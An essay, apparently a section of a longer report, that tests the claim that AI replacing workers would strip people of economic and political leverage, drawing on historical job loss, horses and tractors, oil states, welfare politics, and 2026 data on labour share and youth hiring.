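The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that losing work harms people more when most of their neighbours have lost it too. *When Work Disappears* (1996) describes poor black neighbourhoods in Chicago, using censuses and interviews with residents and employers. In three of these neighbourhoods, the share of men and boys who worked in a typical week fell from 69% in 1950 (aged 14 and over) to 37% in 1990 (aged 16 and over).

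Factories had closed or moved to the suburbs, and many black families with good jobs had also left. A young man who stayed knew fewer people who could recommend him to an employer and saw fewer adults who organised their days around a job. Wilson thought that widespread joblessness contributed to crime and made men less likely to marry. In his view, a poor neighbourhood where people work is much better off than one where they are jobless.

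Critics accepted that the jobs had gone but disagreed about how much that explained. The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton argued that racial segregation had concentrated losses that would otherwise have been spread across many neighbourhoods. Charles Murray had earlier blamed welfare payments for making work and marriage less attractive. Marriage became less common even among black men with steady jobs, so joblessness can't fully explain its decline. Some employers Wilson interviewed said they avoided hiring young black men from the inner city, which means residents faced discrimination as well as a shortage of jobs.

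An experiment in the 1990s, Moving to Opportunity, tested part of Wilson's argument. It offered randomly chosen families in public housing vouchers that they could use only to rent in a neighbourhood with less poverty. The adults later worked and earned no more than adults who received no offer. But children who were under 13 when their families used the voucher earned about 31% more as young adults. This supports Wilson's view that neighbourhoods affect the people who grow up in them. It is weaker evidence about what happens when jobs disappear, because the experiment changed where families lived but not the demand for their work.

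### Deaths of despair

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton called deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease "deaths of despair". They counted about 65,000 in the United States in 1995 and 158,000 in 2017. Most of the increase was among people without a four-year degree. In *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), they argued that the slow loss of good jobs had left these people with less stable marriages, weaker unions and less of a place in their communities. They also blamed drug companies for aggressively selling opioid painkillers, and an expensive health system for holding down wages.

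The economist Christopher Ruhm compared counties over sixteen years and found that changes in their economies explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. Differences in which drugs were available, and how deadly they were, seemed to matter much more. Case and Deaton could answer that they meant a decline over several decades, which his comparison would mostly miss. Other critics pointed out that Americans without degrees had become a smaller and more disadvantaged group, so part of the apparent worsening came from a change in its members. Many European countries also lost factory jobs, without a comparable rise in overdoses.

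The studies of Chinese imports give Case and Deaton some support. Autor and colleagues cite Justin Pierce and Peter Schott's finding that deaths linked to risky behaviour rose in places more exposed to the imports, but Autor and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the effect lasted. Losing good jobs probably caused some of the deaths. The number of deaths probably depended largely on the supply of drugs, and far fewer people might have died from the same loss of work without opioids.

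### Horses and tractors

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which had been useful for thousands of years until engines replaced them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, note that the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, although railways had taken over some of their work. *Learning more from horse employment history* explains that railways also created work for horses. After the Liverpool and Manchester railway opened, daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled in the second half of the nineteenth century.

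Engines eventually did nearly all of a horse's jobs, including the local ones. The number of farm horses and mules in the United States peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). By 1960, only about 3 million were left. Early tractors could plough but couldn't work among growing crops, and even in 1940 most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor. A farmer in 1940 could easily have concluded that farms would always need horses alongside tractors.

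Comparative advantage did not keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre in a day, and a tractor can either plough that acre or haul ten tons for a mile in the same amount of time. Keeping the horse for ploughing frees the tractor to haul. If the hauling earns the farmer 50 cents but the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, he is better off without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needed a stable and someone to look after it. Kulveit and Barnett see the same danger for workers. The comparison with horses therefore refutes the idea that a long record of adapting to machines guarantees future work.

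The comparison with horses is a much weaker guide to what would happen to people who were no longer needed, because horses owned nothing. In 1915, American horses and mules ate the crops from about 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers were using most of the rest to produce food and fibre for people. A person who owned some of that land could have kept it or collected the rent. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider ownership a critical difference between people and horses, but they also quote Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population generally owns little more than 5% of its wealth. For most people, ownership would offer little protection unless a government gave them a larger share.

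Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, recalls Leontief's joke that horses might have got money out of Congress if they had been able to join a political party. Leontief wanted governments to shorten the working week and top up family incomes. The average week in American manufacturing had already fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, while pay rose. The shorter week had shared out the remaining work without anyone having to lose a job.

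Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt. The weavers could reason and riot, but hardly any of them could vote, and they lived in poverty as their trade died out. Drago and Laine fear that AI would also make revolts hopeless. If it did, much would depend on whether votes still had influence.

The fall in horse numbers is also a misleading guide to the danger for people, because farmers bred horses for work and could stop breeding replacements once they bought a tractor. In 1940, inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from American farms, and many farmers kept their old animals out of affection. People have children for their own reasons, so the population wouldn't shrink to match if employers stopped needing workers, and everyone would still need an income.

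People can change occupations far more easily than horses could. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was also saving the work of about 1.7 million farm workers. Factories, offices and shops still had plenty of work for people. Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that there would again be other work, because people would spend some of the money they save on AI-made goods on human work. Even if AI did everything in 85% of the economy, and workers got only 30% of what people spent on the rest, labour would receive 4.5% of all spending.

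Albrecht takes sharing the horse's fate to mean that demand for human work disappears completely, and he is probably right that this is unlikely. But demand for horses didn't disappear completely either, since 3 million remained. If labour's share of income fell to 4.5%, it would be less than a tenth of what it is today. Workers could still be well paid if the economy had grown enough, but they would have little leverage.

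Leontief's own forecast has done badly so far. In 1982, with American unemployment above 10%, he warned that each recession was leaving more people out of work than the last. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) pointed out that unemployment had since dropped to 5.5% or lower several times. The harm from new technology has shown up as disruption and unequal pay. This record is evidence against expecting mass unemployment from every new machine, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI, which could do all human jobs at once, as the engine did with the work of horses.

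### When most people need relief

In each of the human cases, most other people kept their jobs. They bought the cheaper cloth and paid the taxes behind parish relief, unemployment insurance and Medicare. Husbands supported the women who had spun yarn. These cases can show what happens to a minority whose work loses its value, but not what would happen if everyone's did.

Part of the difference is how many workers are left to pay for relief. Suppose 5 workers in every 100 lose their jobs and each receives half the average wage in relief. The other 95 can pay for it with a tax of about 2.6% on their wages. If 50 lose their jobs, the tax rises to 50%. If 90 do, the remaining 10 would have to pay four and a half times what they earn, so the money would have to come from the owners of capital. A larger economy could make that affordable, but no unemployment scheme in these studies had to rely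 on owners alone.

Recovery would also be harder. The weavers' children and the young people in the towns hit by Chinese imports were able to enter new kinds of work, but AGI could do that new work as well.

However, if AI left most people without wages, they could outvote everyone else, so a democracy might treat them much better than it has treated displaced workers in the past. Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports were a minority in most elections, and other voters benefited from cheaper goods.

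## How governments treat people whose labour and taxes they do not need

When workers were displaced in the past, their governments still depended on everyone else's work. Oil states come closer to the situation Drago and Laine fear, because a government can collect billions from its wells with a small workforce. If the intelligence curse argument is sound, people in these countries should fare badly. Many do, but others get free schools and hospitals from rulers who hardly tax them.

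### Oil and democracy

The usual academic definition of a rentier state also requires that its income come from foreigners and involve few workers. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways such income might keep a government authoritarian. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so they may be less inclined to demand a say in how it spends. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for more police. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually promote democracy.

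Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. The effect was largest in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 began to export $10 billion of oil a year, its score would fall by about 0.9 points within five years, while the score of a country ten times as rich would fall by less than 0.2. Exports of food and other farm goods did not have this effect. This fits the idea that governments answer to people whose work they need, because farming employs a lot of people and most of the money goes to private growers. AI would resemble oil more than farming in how many people it employs and who receives the money.

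Ross found that countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes were also more democratic. But the measure combines taxes on people's incomes with taxes on company profits, so a government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits could score as highly as one funded by taxes on its citizens' wages. We can't tell from this result whether taxing people in particular makes a government listen to them.

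### Why the studies disagree

Saudi Arabia is less democratic than Denmark, but the two countries differ in many ways besides oil. Ross allowed for income, religion, region and each country's recent political record, though other lasting differences could remain. He reported in a footnote that oil's effect on democracy was no longer statistically significant when he gave every country its own baseline, which removes the influence of anything about the country that never changes.

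In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, to test whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil or minerals. On the whole, countries did not, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

The two sides could both be reading the same history correctly. Suppose that over thirty years an oil country rises from 1 to 2 on the democracy scale, while a neighbour without oil rises from 4 to 8. Someone who compares the two countries at the end finds the oil country 6 points behind, while someone who compares the oil country with its own past finds a gain of 1 point. Someone who compares the two countries' gains finds that the oil country's is 3 points smaller.

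Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, argue that the only fair comparison is between changes in countries with oil and changes in similar countries without it over the same period. They say Haber and Menaldo left this comparison out when they examined 53 resource-reliant countries one by one. Those countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil became much more so. Even this comparison can mislead if the countries without oil changed for unrelated reasons.

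Haber and Menaldo also ran tests that pooled many countries, so the missing comparison can't explain the whole disagreement. Andersen and Ross attribute the rest to the periods studied. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found no clear harm to democracy from oil before the 1970s, but a marked effect from about 1980. After that year, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They explain the change by nationalisation, before which foreign companies had kept much of the profit. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

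The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, about $2,600 of extra oil income per person lowers a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect begins in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. They acknowledge that these dates do not prove nationalisation was the cause. If it was, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the government. A state that left most AI profits with the companies might still need its people's taxes, though it would then have to deal with some very powerful companies.

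Researchers have since settled on a narrower claim. Ross (2015) concluded that petroleum tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but they too find substantial evidence that it helps existing autocrats stay in power. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology to account for the possibility that well-run countries may be better at finding and pumping oil. It finds that oil impedes democracy but does not cause more coups or civil conflict.

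An autocrat can stay in power either by looking after his people or by repressing them, so we can infer little about how they live from the fact that he is still in power.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and in each country the man who took power in that decade was still ruling. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares how many children died in the two countries. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109.

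Child mortality normally counts deaths before the age of five, while infant mortality counts only those before the first birthday. Every infant death is also a child death, so Equatorial Guinea's child mortality must have been at least as high as the infant figures given, and the real gap is probably wider than it looks. However, the dates make the comparison favourable to Oman, which was already exporting oil in 1971. Equatorial Guinea had no large oil income until the mid-1990s, so it had much less time to spend it. That can explain some of the gap, but it hardly explains why infant mortality was still above the sub-Saharan African average under a government with that much money.

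Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers spent money on their people because they feared a revolution. Oil money alone had not led to such spending. Sultan Said, who ruled when the oil was found, gave 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would breed rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By then he was fighting an uprising in the southern region of Dhofar. The rebels resented that the country remained poor while oil money came in, and in 1968 their movement became openly Marxist and set out to take over the whole country.

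When a second group began attacks in the north in 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support. Within days, Qaboos ordered new schools and clinics. Oman went from 750 pupils that June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and from 3 schools in 1970 to 68 in 1973. There was enough oil money for him to keep spending heavily on the army as well, and the rebels had lost by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog tested whether the pattern in Oman held elsewhere by looking at countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They compared countries that faced a serious movement to overthrow the government with a weighted blend of countries that did not. In oil states, such movements led to better access to schools and health care over the next fifteen years, and put an extra 15% of the age group in secondary school. Rulers in these states increased repression at the same time. Separatist movements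 had no such consistent effect on services, probably because building schools everywhere doesn't win over people who want to break away. Nor did revolutionary movements in countries without oil, whose governments had less to spend.

These comparisons cover few oil states, and revolts don't happen at random. Drago and Laine's argument depends on the claim that oil states without a revolt treat people worse than ordinary states do, which Eibl and Hertog did not test. But the evidence refutes the idea that a government with no need for its people's taxes will always neglect them.

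If Oman's rulers built schools because they feared revolution, the AI surveillance and drones that Drago and Laine expect would give rulers less reason to build them. Drago and Laine also warn that such rulers could go back on their bargain. Oman's rulers have not done so, and they still provide schools and hospitals even though the revolutionary movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s. Eibl and Hertog suggest that cutting popular programmes gives opponents something to unite around, but that would protect people only for as long as their opposition could still cause trouble. *The Intelligence Curse* also points out that rulers have a reason to prepare their people for other work because oil runs out, whereas AI would not run out.

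Being useful to an economy does not guarantee good treatment. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. Citizens get generous benefits and well-paid government jobs, while many of the migrants live in crowded dormitories and have to leave if they lose their jobs. These economies need the migrants far more than most citizens. Citizenship has counted for more than work, perhaps because the rulers want citizens' loyalty.

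### Countries that were already democratic

Democracy might protect people better than an autocrat's fear does. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) compared each of twelve developing countries that had found oil with a blend of countries that had similar histories but no comparable oil. On average, the oil countries were 8% less democratic afterward than their comparison blends. India and Colombia, the only two that had been highly democratic beforehand, showed no clear effect.

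Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that good institutions can break the resource curse. But two countries are weak evidence, and Norway, Drago and Laine's main example, is not among the twelve. The study also uses the year when oil discoveries peaked as its event, rather than the year of the first find, so it measures what rulers did once they could expect less new oil.

Some of the comparisons are also strained. The blend of countries compared with India is mostly Japan and Costa Rica. The blend for Vietnam is about a third Bulgaria and a third Mali, and it became a democracy while Vietnam stayed a one-party state. But Vietnam's oil discoveries peaked in 1975, the year a communist army won the war there, and that victory seems a likelier reason than oil for the continued one-party rule.

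Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil find has not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts. But production began only in 2019, so the country's politics have had little time to decay.

### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades when it found oil. Its government puts the oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. In 2025, the fund held over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Under a rule that parties of left and right have largely kept, governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return, currently about 3% a year, or around $9,000 per person. The money goes into the national budget, not to individuals.

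Norway's oil fund is good evidence that a democracy can share a windfall for a generation without politicians raiding it, but weaker evidence about a government that doesn't need its people. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norway's state revenue at only about 30%, and most of the rest depends on people who work and spend. The government therefore still needed the work and taxes of the voters who protected the fund.

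Alaska's government is closer to a rentier state. For decades oil paid for most of its general spending, and it abolished its income tax in 1980. It also saves part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Politicians treated the dividend as untouchable for most of that time. In 1999, when the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, 83% said no.

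Then the price of oil collapsed, and by 2016 Alaska had a deficit of more than $3 billion. The governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A family of four lost about $4,100, which was a fifth of the income of a family living on $20,000 but only 2% for one living on $200,000. An income tax would have taken more from the richer family, but the legislature would not pass one.

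A state senator sued, and in 2017 Alaska's supreme court ruled for the governor, Bill Walker. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the dividend depends on each year's budget, like other state spending. Walker was unpopular by then and abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising bigger dividends and repayment of what people had lost, but he could not get the legislature to pay for all of it. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, though prices had more than tripled.

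The dividend survived, but it shrank when the government wanted the money. Alaskans cared a great deal about the payment and elected a governor who promised to restore it, but this wasn't enough to protect it. The new public funds that Sanders and others propose would face the same pressure unless the law protected the payments as well as the capital.

A payment that is too small may also do harm. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while a small share can trigger it. Of the methods it compares, paying people directly prevents conflict best.

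### Why elites shared the vote

Alaskans and Norwegians could already vote when the oil money came. Whether people would keep an effective vote in an AI economy depends partly on whether the reasons those in power had for granting it would still apply.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that Western elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. Suppose crowds fill a capital city and the king promises to double relief for the poor. Once the crowds go home, he has no reason to keep his word, and they know it. If he lets them vote, they can demand relief at every election without rioting again. In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 followed riots in Bristol and Nottingham, though it mostly gave the vote to the middle class. Sultan Qaboos of Oman faced a similar threat and gave his people schools but no real share of power. Eibl and Hertog think rulers with oil prefer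 to provide welfare because it costs them little and leaves them in control.

Others put more weight on mass armies, though the best-known evidence concerns taxes rather than the vote. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries raised taxes on the rich steeply when they conscripted millions of men, because it seemed unfair to demand lives from the poor and not money from the wealthy. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. Widening the vote had much less effect on these taxes, which suggests that voters would not necessarily tax AI owners.

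War also sometimes led governments to extend the vote. In 1918 Britain gave it to nearly all men over 21, and men who had served in the war could vote at 19. But neither theory explains why New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when nobody expected them to revolt or needed them as soldiers. Campaigners there persuaded enough people, and politicians were also thinking about elections. Swiss men granted women the national vote in a 1971 referendum, very late but under no threat.

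AI that did the work of police and soldiers would weaken one of these causes, the fear of revolution, more than the others. Uprisings often succeed when troops change sides, as Romania's did in 1989, and machines that obeyed their orders would not change sides. They would also make it easier to abolish elections, since a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

The decline in the need for soldiers provides a partial test. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its top rate of income tax has since fallen from 70% to 37%. This fits Scheve and Stasavage's theory, although there were other reasons for the cuts. But Americans no longer liable to serve kept the vote, and spending on pensions and health care continued to grow. Carvalho traces welfare states to the fear of unrest, but says their commitments have since grown until they are largely unsustainable. Something other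 than fear must have kept them growing after the danger of unrest had passed.

Elections give politicians a self-interested reason to keep such promises, and voters rarely think it right to take the vote from their neighbours. AI would not remove either protection by itself, but both work only while the people who control it accept election results. Until now, anyone who wanted to ignore a result has needed the help of many other people.

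### Pensioners, children and disabled people

Pensioners are the hardest group of non-workers for Drago and Laine to explain. A government may get back the money it spends on a child's schooling through taxes, but it will never get back the cost of an 85-year-old's hip replacement. Yet rich countries spend more on pensions than on almost anything else.

Old people's votes help to explain why governments support them. In 1959, 35% of Americans over 65 were poor by the official measure, against 27% of children. By 2024 the rates were about 10% for over-65s and 14% for children. In 2021 Congress temporarily paid most parents a larger tax credit, and child poverty fell to 5.2% by a broader measure. Congress then let the increase lapse, and the rate was 12.4% the next year. No Congress has let pensions fall like that. Parents vote too, but they have other things to vote about, while pensioners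 watch their pensions closely.

Past work also affects how governments treat people, and American disability benefits nearly isolate its effect. Two adults, both with the right to vote, can have the same condition and pass the same medical test. If one has worked and paid enough payroll tax, she gets disability insurance, which averages about $1,630 a month in 2026. The other, disabled since birth and never employed, gets at most $994 a month from the federal government and usually loses it if she has more than $2,000 in savings. The benefits differ partly because the insurance replaces lost wages, but Congress is plainly stricter with people who have never paid in.

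The pattern is similar in China, where people can't vote their government out. Retired employees in its cities receive pensions averaging more than 3,000 yuan a month. Most elderly villagers get around 200, although many spent decades supplying the cities with cheap grain. City workers paid far more into the system, but they would also be more dangerous to the government if they protested.

New Zealand is an exception. Its state pension depends on age and years of residence, so someone who never had a job can receive as much as a retired executive. A country can therefore treat an income as a right of membership rather than a reward for work. New Zealand has done this for decades, though with working taxpayers to fund it.

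If past work were governments' main reason for generosity, it would protect people for one generation at most. A nurse who lost her job to AI at fifty could say she had earned her pension, but that argument would not help her grandson, who never had the chance to work.

Family ties help every group. Nearly everyone has old parents or expects to be old, and state pensions spare working adults from having to support their parents. Relatives also speak up for people who can't defend themselves, and the worst case on record suggests how much this protection depends on who the relatives are. From 1939, the Nazi government murdered disabled people whom its propaganda described as a burden on the nation, and it had killed about 70,000 in gas chambers by August 1941. Families found out and protested. That month a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, warned in a sermon that the same reasoning would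 condemn wounded soldiers and worn-out workers, and Hitler halted the gassings within weeks.

Historians disagree about how much the protests had to do with it, and doctors went on killing patients in secret by starvation and injection. But any effect the protests had was on a government that needed the protesters to fight and make weapons. If AI did both, a similar government would have less to lose by ignoring protesters.

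Moral concern is harder to measure, because people who receive help at home usually also have votes or relatives there. Foreign aid is the closest measure, since its recipients generally have neither in the donor country. In 2024 the main donor governments gave 0.33% of national income in aid, while rich countries' public social spending was about 21% of GDP. Some aid serves the donor's own interests, so the 0.33% probably overstates generosity to foreigners.

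How much that level of concern would provide depends on how rich AI made the economy. If output were $100 before AI and workers earned $60 of it, 0.33% of output would be $3.30 after a tenfold increase, about a twentieth of their lost wages. After a hundredfold increase it would be $33, a little over half. People would probably give more to neighbours than to strangers abroad, at least while they still thought of them as neighbours.

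## What hiring, pay and spending show by late 2026

No government has yet had to support a population that AI has put out of work. But decoupling, in which the gains of firms and governments depend less on people's work and skills, should show up in economic data well before most wages disappear. Some of the expected signs have appeared in the United States, but they could have several causes, and part of the change began before firms had much AI to use.

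### Labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers, labour's share of income should fall, and keep falling even when jobs are plentiful. It fell to a new low of 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, a figure BLS revised down from 53.0%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits fell from 50.9% of gross domestic income in 2025 to 49.6% in that quarter. It adds that 2026 may be the first year in records going back to 1929 in which employees received less than half.

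The labour share falls when output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. Over the year to the third quarter, BLS recorded growth of 2.4% in output per hour and 0.7% in real hourly pay. That 1.7-point gap would lower a labour share of 53.6% to about 52.7%. The figure is approximate because consumer prices don't move exactly in line with the prices firms charge. Workers' pay bought slightly more than a year before, but they got a smaller share of the total. Relative disempowerment would begin this way, but the same thing happens in any profit boom.

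Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial companies rose 18.7% over the same year. Fortune (2026) reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind companies' record margins largely predate the AI boom.

The business cycle may also explain some of the fall in labour's share. In a recession, sales drop faster than payrolls, so the share rises. It then falls in the recovery and, before 2000, usually rose again later. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) finds that the path since the pandemic resembles those older cycles, though the late rise hasn't come yet. It also finds that the decline happened within industries, and that almost none of it came from output shifting to industries that employ fewer people. AI would produce the same pattern if it replaced some staff in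 every industry, but the declines after the 2001 and 2008 recessions followed that pattern too.

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein is more worried, because labor's share of income has kept falling while unemployment was low. Workers who can easily find another job should be able to push for a larger share. He blames weak bargaining power, the tax code and the political influence of capital as well as AI, and doesn't expect the decline to reverse soon.

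Some of the measured decline in the labour share reflects how business owners report their income. If a change in tax rules leads a dentist who owns her practice to replace a $300,000 salary with $150,000 in salary and $150,000 in profit, the statistics can record a fall in labour income even though she does the same work. The rules require owners to pay themselves a "reasonable wage", but Platypus Economics observes that they tend to choose the wage that minimises their tax. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that businesses changing their legal form for tax reasons accounted for a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017.

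*Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, by DiSalvo and York, subtracts two parts of gross income that nobody receives as capital income. About 17 cents of every dollar covers the wear and tear of buildings, equipment and software, and nearly 10 cents goes to taxes on production, imports and company profits. Employees got 68.3% of what was left in the second quarter of 2026, against about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s. Capital's share of this net income has still risen, from 17% in 2000 to 22.6%, but the largest jump came in 2020 and 2021, before firms had today's AI tools.

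They are right that the owners of capital don't receive half of American income. But their measure has a serious weakness as a test of decoupling, because AI chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly. Suppose a firm with $100 of income pays $60 in wages, sets aside $10 for worn-out equipment and keeps $30. After replacing some staff with AI, it pays $45 in wages, sets aside $35 for chips and keeps $20. Labour's share of net income, which excludes the money set aside, rises from 67% to 69%, although total wages have fallen by a quarter. The gross measure, which includes that money, is better for judging how far production still depends on workers, though the net measure is better for judging how much the owners are gaining.

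Labour's share of income has also fallen in other countries, though more gently. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that output per hour worldwide grew by 58% between 2004 and 2024 while labour income grew by only 53%, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024). If workers had started with $54 of every $100, they would have ended with a little over $52. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the ILO's measure counts the earnings of the self-employed as well as employees' pay, so it should miss fewer workers in countries with many street vendors and small farmers. Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline* reported that nearly 40% of the fall came between 2020 and 2022, when few firms were using chatbots.

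### Young workers in exposed jobs

Drago and Laine predicted that firms would cut graduate hiring before they dismissed anyone. The best evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first released in August 2025. It tracked firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

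Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

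Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left those jobs also fell. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. This is close to what Drago and Laine described.

The number of jobs involved is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations at the start, so the 11% drop amounts to at most 0.6% of all the jobs in the sample. Total employment in these firms grew by about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

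AI may not have caused the whole gap. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, and something else may have hurt graduates in particular, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. Young people's employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations, and the difference drops to 9 once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for how many graduates each occupation employs. But AI is especially good at the formal knowledge that universities teach, so allowing for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

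Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in them rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations and has since fallen by 30, so the first 13 points of the fall only undid the boom. The remaining 17 are harder to explain as a reversal of the boom, because the decline continued for more than three years after those gains were gone. Higher interest rates don't seem to be responsible either, since allowing for them leaves the gap almost unchanged.

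Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so young workers nationwide may have fared better than those in the ADP records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

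### The Danish records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared Danish workers who use AI with people in the same occupations who don't. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountancy, software development, journalism and customer support. They matched the answers to official monthly records, then checked whether the gap in earnings and hours between users and non-users had changed since chatbots arrived.

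Two years after ChatGPT's release, researchers could rule out that chatbots had changed earnings or hours by more than 2% on average, in either direction. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some had new duties, such as checking AI's output. About 17% of users reported new duties where the employer had an AI policy, compared with 8% where it had none.

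Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at employers that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others. This suggests that the employers encouraging chatbot use probably weren't simply replacing young workers with AI.

This is good evidence against a large early effect, but it doesn't rule out two other effects. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to cut trainee posts because they think AI will soon do the work, and even firms that don't use AI yet could do this. Firms that don't use AI might also hire less because they are losing customers to those that do. In both cases, AI would reduce hiring at both users and non-users, so comparing the two groups wouldn't show it.

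The records also end in December 2024, when most of these workers had chatbots that answered questions. AI agents that can finish a day's programming came later, and the American gap has widened since then. The Danish results show that little had happened in the first two years, but they are weak evidence about 2026.

In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). An ILO review that month concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

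### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first employers to shrink, since most of the work is conversation and much of it is scripted. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline started in rich countries. The number of customer service representatives in the United States has fallen 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

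The Philippine industry nevertheless added about 60,000 workers in 2025. The Straits Times puts the total at 1.68 million across contact centres and business process firms, which includes some people who process paperwork rather than answer phones. That count also comes from a trade association, while Revelio bases its estimates largely on online professional profiles, so the two may cover different workers.

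Even if they were, both figures could be right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 call-centre workers in the world are in the Philippines. If their number grows to 104 while the world total falls to 947, the number in other countries falls from 900 to 843, or about 6%. Companies that want to save money can move some calls to Manila while automating others. The periods also differ, because the Philippine figure covers 2025 and misses the steepest part of Revelio's decline.

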